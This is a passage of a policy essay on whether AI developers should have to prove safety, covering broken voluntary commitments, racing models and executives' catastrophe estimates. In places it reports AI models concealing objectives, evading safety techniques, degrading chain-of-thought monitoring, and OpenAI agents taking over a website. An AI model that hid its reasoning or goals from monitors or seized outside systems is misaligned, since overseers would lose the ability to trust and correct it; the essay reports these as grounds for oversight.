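However, OpenAI kept a promise to "halt further development" of any model that reached a "Critical" level of danger until it specified adequate safeguards. It had to act on that promise in August 2026, when it determined that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at that level.

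OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company attributed this slowdown partly to the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

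The pause was unprecedented, and OpenAI said that it had incurred "great cost" and delays. It also said that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The pause is the best evidence that a voluntary promise can restrain a company when it matters.

But OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pause, along with some training of Astra that met the new security requirements. The framework allowed this if those requirements were adequate for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI also judged whether they were. It had not published a standard for such models in advance. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still planning the update when it announced the pause.

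### Late and missing reports

Several companies have been slow to publish safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results. Google said the early version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without an equivalent report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

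Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish the model card until more than a month later. It also missed its own May deadline for finishing a safety framework. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, had still not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed it in 2026.

Late reports matter, even if they may seem a minor failing compared with abandoning a promise to pause. If a company publishes its test results three weeks after releasing a model, outsiders can't use them to object before millions of people have access, and even a one-day delay would be too long for a model with published weights.

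### What companies did without being forced

Voluntary commitments have also achieved a good deal. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. The company applied them in 2025 even though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the policy's threshold.

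In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic also voluntarily restricted the release of Mythos Preview and gave METR access to its internal systems.

OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model it had trained for long tasks because the model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests, and disclosed what had happened in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*.

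Nobody knows how many similar problems companies have kept to themselves. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German website until other people found out, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company deserves credit for disclosing some incidents voluntarily, but the public can't assume that it has disclosed the worst ones.

### How far law has replaced promises

Several governments have now turned parts of these promises into law:

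| Measure | When it takes effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model |
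| US executive order of June 2026 | Already in effect | Lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Has much the same requirements as California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2028 for its disclosure rules | Adds compulsory outside audits |

The state laws mainly hold developers to rules that the developers write themselves. California requires a company to explain how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, but does not set that level itself. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. For comparison, the experts Forlini cites estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

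California's law also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after the law took effect. Companies have a reason to promise less, because a company that follows a weak framework complies with the law but may violate it by breaking a strict one.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how it meets California and EU requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A court might still hold a company to both documents, especially if the company misled the public about one of them, but separating them makes it less clear which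 promises are legally binding.

Stronger state rules have failed to become law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Legislators also removed requirements for outside evaluation from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. CSIS concludes that the bills that succeeded were more modest and resembled what companies already did.

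The Trump administration briefly considered something closer to requiring proof of safety. After Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process in which models would be released "after they've been proven safe". But the order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release. The tests may produce useful evidence, but the agreements do not give the centre power to block a model's release.

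The EU's rules are stronger because the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they go ahead with a model only if they determine that its serious risks are acceptable. This puts the burden on the developer to justify going ahead, but the developer also makes the first judgment, and a model doesn't need the Commission's approval before release.

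OpenAI now says that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September 2026 to call for compulsory national rules, and said that OpenAI was supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before.

The statement matters because it comes from a company that benefits from setting its own rules. Lehane also wrote that developers should have to demonstrate effective safeguards against models that go against their developers' intentions. But the statement does not commit OpenAI to accepting a regulator's veto, and the company's federal blueprint does not include one.

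### Who should be able to change the promise

Companies have been better at keeping promises to test their models and publish frameworks than at keeping promises to pause. The American laws therefore mostly enforce the commitments that companies were already most likely to keep. They are still useful because they can penalize a company that publishes nothing or ignores its own framework, but they would not stop a company from abandoning a promise to pause when pausing became expensive.

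This is a strong argument for binding rules, but it does not by itself show that developers should have to prove safety, because giving a regulator the power to block dangerous models would also constrain a company that had changed its mind. Even a much narrower law would help, such as one that let a company improve its tests freely but required a regulator's approval before it weakened a promise to delay or withhold a dangerous model.

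Anthropic's experience with biological risks gives advocates a better argument for requiring proof. The company could not show whether the risk was low or high, but it applied stronger safeguards anyway. A regulator that had to show danger could not have required those safeguards on the same evidence. If a legislature wants developers to be equally careful when safeguards cost more, it has to put the burden of persuasion on them or let the regulator act on weaker evidence.

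In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that developers of dangerous models should make a strong argument that the models are safe, and that outside bodies should ideally decide whether each argument is good enough. This is close to affirmative safety, and asks far more of developers than the bill Anthropic circulated in October, under which the government would have to show an imminent danger.

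But Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise also count against a strict requirement. A law that applied to all its competitors would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, but it would not make ambiguous tests clearer or an impossible security standard easier to meet. The broken and weakened promises are good evidence that developers should not make the final decision on whether to proceed, but they do not show how sure of safety a regulator should be before approving a system.

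## Would competition undo voluntary restraint even among careful developers?

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises least when a close competitor is careless. A company that sincerely wanted to be careful could adopt the same policy. If it delays a model to test it, it alone bears the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer model. Meanwhile, a less careful company may take its customers and its lead. Advocates of binding rules conclude that voluntary restraint can fail even if nobody is dishonest.

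### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or careless. In each cell of this table, A's earnings come first:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or careless. If B is careful, A earns 4 by being careless and 3 by being careful. If B is careless, A earns 2 by being careless and 1 by being careful. A earns more by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both end up careless and earn 2 each, though they would earn 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a developer that trusts its rival's promise still earns more by breaking its own.

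A penalty for carelessness solves the problem if it is above 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a careless developer's payoff is 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one, so being careful has the higher payoff in both cases. If the regulator catches only a quarter of careless developers, the penalty has to be above 4.

Now suppose that two careful developers earn 5 each, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more. A developer facing a careful rival no longer gains by being careless, since it would earn 4 instead of 5, but it still does better to be careless if its rival is. Each developer therefore wants to be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. A pledge that each could verify, for instance through inspections, might then be enough to keep both careful without any penalty.

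The likelihood of disaster can also change which choice is better. In the original version of the game, suppose each careless developer adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower each developer's payoff by 20. Being careless against a careful rival is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from being careful. Being careful is also better against a careless rival. If each careless developer adds only a 1% chance of disaster, being careless is better again. Developers who disagree about the danger may therefore expect different payoffs from the same choices, and the least worried developer has the most reason to race.

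Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring smaller rewards than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, a developer or country that understood its own interests would slow down.

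### How knowing more can raise the danger

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

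A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. When another parameter, μ, is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
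|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, but one that does know may cut corners because it expects to lose otherwise. When everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. In the bottom row, knowing rivals' skill as well as one's own is safer than knowing only one's own, so more information is not always worse.

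This result counts against requiring developers to test their models and disclose what they find, since published test results show developers how close their rivals are. But the information in the model is about each team's skill, not how careful it is. In the two-developer game with earnings of 5 each, learning that a rival is careful makes it worthwhile to be careful too. A law could therefore require developers to publish their safeguards but report the most sensitive results about their models' abilities only to a regulator.

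The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race and one winner, and the teams can't make agreements. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and one that loses its lead may get it back. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams to reduce the danger.

### When pledges work

Later models let developers make agreements. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study a race in which careless developers save the cost of safety and work faster, but may lose everything they have gained in an accident. If they work *s* times as fast as careful ones, the outcome depends on the chance of an accident:

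- Below 1 − 1/*s*, carelessness wins and is also best for the developers as a group.
- Between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), the group would do better if everyone were careful, but carelessness wins.
- Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), being careful wins without any help.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Penalties for carelessness are useful when the risk is between the two limits, but below 33% they discourage speed that benefits the group. A regulator that doesn't know the risk can't tell whether penalties would help or harm.

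Han and colleagues propose that developers choose whether to sign an agreement to be careful. Anyone who signs and then cheats is slowed down as punishment, while those who never sign are left alone. In much of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy is to offer to sign, be careful if the other developer signs too, punish cheating, and be careless if the other refuses. The agreement produces more care than penalties alone when punishing also hurts the developer who does it, and it doesn't discourage speed when the risk is low. It works about as well when an outside institution does the punishing.

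These "voluntary commitments" are more like contracts than like the safety frameworks that companies have rewritten. In the model, some developers sign the agreement and then ignore it if punishing a violator harms the punisher as much as the violator.

The model also counts only the careless developer's loss from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the model, acknowledges that other developers and society may suffer too. If an accident also caused outsiders losses worth nine times the prize for winning the race, carelessness would be best overall only when the chance of an accident was below about 3%, instead of 33%. The worry about over-regulation is therefore much weaker when the harm could be catastrophic.

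An experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

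The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just made one. The evidence that players took fewer risks when they were ahead was weaker, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Since the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, somebody should repeat the experiment before a legislature relies on it.

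### Pressure on the leading companies

In July 2026, 1,171 staff at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories, who include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

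*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Developers have to earn a return on that spending, partly by keeping customers from switching to cheaper models with published weights.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress and warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies.

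Both companies have since slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

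These delays show that competition doesn't rule out all restraint, but it may limit how much a company will accept alone. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's wait may be shorter partly because it is an experiment, but the difference is what one would expect from a company that would be more careful if its rivals had to be too.

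Caution can also benefit a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good safety practices attract staff. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

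Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading AI company encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that even the best safety practices are inadequate.

The companies' statements are not neutral evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A leader may benefit from a rule that slows everyone equally, because its rivals then have less chance to catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. These motives are reason to distrust the companies' preferred rules, but they don't refute the argument about competition, because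 that argument depends on companies following their commercial interests.

### Rivals abroad

An American law could apply to foreign companies that sell AI to Americans, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model in China. Critics such as Sacks object that a strict law would let less careful rivals catch up.

Amodei partly agrees, and says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. But the lead may not be long enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies were six months ahead, using their whole lead would give them at most half of that time.

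The United States could lengthen its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Amodei supports such controls, and Mowshowitz backs three related bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Mowshowitz also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. However, chip controls might increase enmity between the two countries. Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it could also make an agreement harder to reach.

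An agreement between countries would address the objection directly. Roussel, Lauwaert and Swoboda (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That is plausible if the US and Chinese governments both think losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race, but President Trump's view that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" suggests that the US government doesn't see it that way. Each country would also need to verify that the other was complying. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but wouldn't limit what either country builds.

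The foreign-rival objection matters more the longer a rule would delay American developers. A three-week test would use up little of a six-month lead, but a requirement to prove safety could use up all of it if nobody knew how to do so. The objection is weakest against a duty to test and disclose, and strongest against holding back every model of doubtful safety. It is also weaker if the model is dangerous, because an American company that builds it first could cause the same disaster.

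### Equal rules or proof of safety?

A rule that binds every developer in a country removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, whether it requires them to wait 60 days, admit evaluators or meet a security standard. The government might not have to write the rule itself. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so the government could let companies sign a binding agreement and then enforce it.

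Equal rules work best when a regulator can easily check whether companies have followed them. A regulator can count days or inspect a data centre, but it would find it harder to tell whether a developer looked carefully enough for signs of deception in its model. If the regulator had to prove carelessness and could do so only a quarter of the time, the penalty in the two-developer game would have to be above 4. Requiring developers to show that they had been careful would catch more careless ones, so a smaller penalty would be enough. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on developers for precautions that are hard for outsiders to check.

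Requiring proof of safety would also change what developers race for. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine company can't collect its prize until it has shown the authorities that its vaccine is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually just release its product. If AI developers needed approval too, the first to build a model would gain little unless it could also show that the model was safe. But a developer can profit from a model before release by using it to build the next one, so the rule would have to cover internal use.

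Equal rules also don't resolve honest disagreements about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Suppose ten developers could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them releases it. Making them all wait 60 days would help only if they used the time to improve their judgment. A single, equally fallible regulator deciding for all ten would have only a 10% chance of allowing the model.

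Competitive pressure is a good reason to give a regulator the final decision, though a regulator with the power to block development would also have it. Competition also explains why the rule should bind every developer. It doesn't settle what the regulator should do when the evidence is inconclusive, except where requiring developers to prove safety is the only practical way to detect carelessness.

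## What weight do developers' own estimates of catastrophe carry?

Some of the people competing to build frontier models say that AI could kill everyone. If a crib maker announced a 10% chance that its next crib would trap a child, a regulator could ask the company to explain itself without first gathering its own evidence. Advocates of requiring proof of safety argue that AI developers have likewise supplied the first evidence of danger themselves, so they should have to answer it.

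Courts often give weight to statements that damage the speaker, because people seldom make such statements unless they believe them. Senator Bernie Sanders used this kind of argument when announcing the bill to ban superintelligence. In a statement from his office, he said that company leaders admit that they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, and that it would therefore be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

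### What developers have said

Dario Amodei's estimate is the best known, and its wording has changed over time. In 2023 he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole at 10–25%, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). By June 2026 his estimate was 10–25% again, but for the collapse of civilisation, according to a summary of the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Journalists have restated this as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", as Nolan (2026) did in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, although a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying.

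Sam Altman's best-known warnings don't include a probability. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Axios reported that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called it "actually pretty high" while remaining optimistic.

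The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023, along with hundreds of researchers and public figures. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't include a probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could have signed it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher there, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added that more senior employees are more concerned, Fortune (2026) reported. Hubinger's is the only one of these estimates that specifies both an event and a deadline.

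### Warnings that come with reasons

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026. The essay gives no probability, but its reasons, some of them based on tests that outsiders can't see, are more useful to a regulator than a percentage.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids training models on how this text looks, so that the models have no incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything out.

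Pachocki concludes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He recommends turning companies' safety frameworks into compulsory "safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. This proposal would be the strongest of the three demands if developers had to show that they met the bar before continuing.

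Anthropic's share-offering filing of 26 October 2026 warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and their lawyers tend to list anything that could later lead to a lawsuit, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

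The filing's more specific admissions are better evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. A regulator could ask Anthropic for those measurements and OpenAI for the tests behind Pachocki's warning, which is much more than it could do with a bare "10%".

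### The comparison with nuclear reactors

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the race to build powerful AI to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, which is within Amodei's range.

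The US goal of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 years works out at 0.01% a year for each reactor. Amodei's 25% looks 2,500 times as high, but it is a total over an unstated period and covers the whole AI industry. If the yearly chance of an event is *h* and stays the same, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If each of the country's roughly 100 commercial reactors barely met the goal, the chance of core damage at one or more over 40 years would be 1 − 0.9999^4,000, or about 33%, which is higher than any of Amodei's figures.

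The difference is in what the events would do. A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and nobody died in the accident. Amodei is talking about the collapse of civilisation. The reactor goal is therefore a lenient standard to hold AI to, and the estimates mostly fail it anyway:

| Total chance of catastrophe | Yearly chance if spread over 10 years | Yearly chance if spread over 100 years |
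|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8% (280 times the reactor goal) | 0.29% (29 times) |
| 10% | 1.05% (105 times) | 0.11% (11 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.01% (equal to the goal) | 0.001% (a tenth of the goal) |

The table assumes the danger is the same every year. Hubinger is mainly worried about AI systems improving themselves until they are superintelligent. Most of that risk might come in a single year, which a yearly average would hide.

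### Other people's forecasts

People who don't run AI companies have also made estimates:

| Forecasters | Date | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
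| AI experts | 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 70% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the researchers' average was 16.2%, much higher than their median, because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked about similar outcomes in four ways. Its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other.

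The survey may still overstate researchers' concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed to assume the perspective of people who expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 20,000 researchers were invited and 2,778 took part, and the worried ones may have been more likely to reply. Such self-selection can matter a great deal, as when people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50% in answer to a similar question.

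The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the superforecasters gave a median estimate of 9% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with the specialists' 20%. The gap was wider for AI, where the specialists' estimate was almost six times the superforecasters'.

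It is hard to know which group to trust. Specialists know more about AI, but people who think it is dangerous may be more likely to specialise in its risks. Superforecasters have good records, but not on questions about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers hope that forecasts for 2030 will show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are old.

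The Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (May and June 2026), asked about much smaller disasters, and this time the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts. The survey's figure of fifty deaths is close to the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's draft bill. People who disagree about extinction may therefore agree that the harms those bills cover are likely.

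*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the survey's extinction question to 241 language models and got an answer of about 10%. This adds little to the human estimates, since the models were trained on text that includes them.

### Guesses about the whole industry

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. But he says anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people on the list mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of control. People who run AI companies have better information about their own models, but their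 estimates are still guesses.

The estimates also aren't about any particular product. Hubinger said the risk from present models is low, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, so a regulator couldn't use Hubinger's 10% estimate to justify withdrawing the current version of Claude.

Suppose five developers each release three models a year for ten years. If a 10% risk of catastrophe were spread evenly over those 150 models, each would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of causing it. That is still 70 times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues give as an example threshold for a loss of control. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, and one model that can improve itself might carry nearly all of it. The warnings are a better reason to examine such a model closely before its developer uses it internally than to hold back every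 new chatbot.

Amodei also argues that Anthropic lowers the chance of catastrophe more than it raises it. If so, stopping Anthropic alone would make the world more dangerous. Outsiders can't check his claim, and every other developer could make the same one. Even if he is right, a company that reduces the overall risk can still release an unsafe model.

### Marketing and self-interest

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or fear marketing. A company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. People usually believe a company's warnings about its own product because they hurt the company, and that reason is weaker if the warnings raise its share price. Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential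 is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

Marketing can't explain all the warnings. Coxon left Anthropic before receiving any of its shares, but still has equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman warned of extinction years before OpenAI had anything to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger.

Companies might also exaggerate the danger to get rules that only they can afford to follow. OpenAI says it wants requirements for a handful of well-resourced developers and none for start-ups, and Lehane writes that a federal law should avoid "entrenching incumbents". The best way to check is to read the bills a company supports and see whom they would burden.

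Someone can reject developers' predictions of catastrophe and still want the companies held accountable for them. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that developers should stop running agents for long periods with hacking tools and no supervision, because such agents could do great harm without being superintelligent.

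A regulator can ask a company for the evidence behind its estimate of catastrophe without deciding whether the company is sincere. The regulator needs to see the reasons for a sincere estimate, and the request will also expose an exaggerated one, which is useful for the company's investors to know.

### A hundredth of the risk

Advocates can answer most of these doubts by assuming the estimates are 100 times too high. A 10% estimate would then become 0.1%, which over a decade is the same yearly rate as the safety goal for core damage at a single reactor. No nuclear regulator would accept that rate for an accident that could kill 8 billion people. Even the superforecasters' 2.1% is far above what other industries allow, though that estimate was for an event that might leave most people alive.

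This is a good answer to the objection that the estimates are too rough to matter. But some experts think the estimates are more than 100 times too high. LeCun's is less than a thousandth of Amodei's lowest. Other industries' risk limits also reflect what people would lose by going without the product. In Jones's model, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction did not justify even a year's delay if AI would halve the death rate. A risk that would close a nuclear plant may therefore still be worth taking for the benefits of AI.

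### What a developer should have to answer

In American discrimination law, a worker who makes a modest initial case requires the employer to give a reason for its decision, but the burden of persuading the court stays with the worker. Similarly, a developer that warns of catastrophe should have to produce the tests and internal findings behind the warning. If that evidence leaves a particular model's safety in doubt, a guess about the whole industry is little help in deciding whether to release the model.

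A warning about a specific system is different because it can give the regulator direct evidence against that system, as when a developer reports that it can no longer monitor a model it is about to release. If a company asked to build the self-improving system that Hubinger fears while its own experts put the chance of extinction at 10%, it could hardly expect the regulator to presume the system safe. With a risk that high, the argument from irreversible harm supports making the company wait while the regulator learns more.

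However, the law should require every developer of frontier models to produce evidence, whatever its leaders say about the risk. If the duty applied only to companies that had issued warnings, Anthropic would have to produce evidence while a company whose chief executive agreed with LeCun would not, and executives would soon learn not to voice their worries.

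## Can any developer prove that its system is safe?

Requiring a company to prove its system safe before proceeding is reasonable only if some system could meet that requirement, and critics doubt that any could. When an advocate proposed the rule on an internet forum in 2023, one reader replied that it would amount to a ban on AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like.

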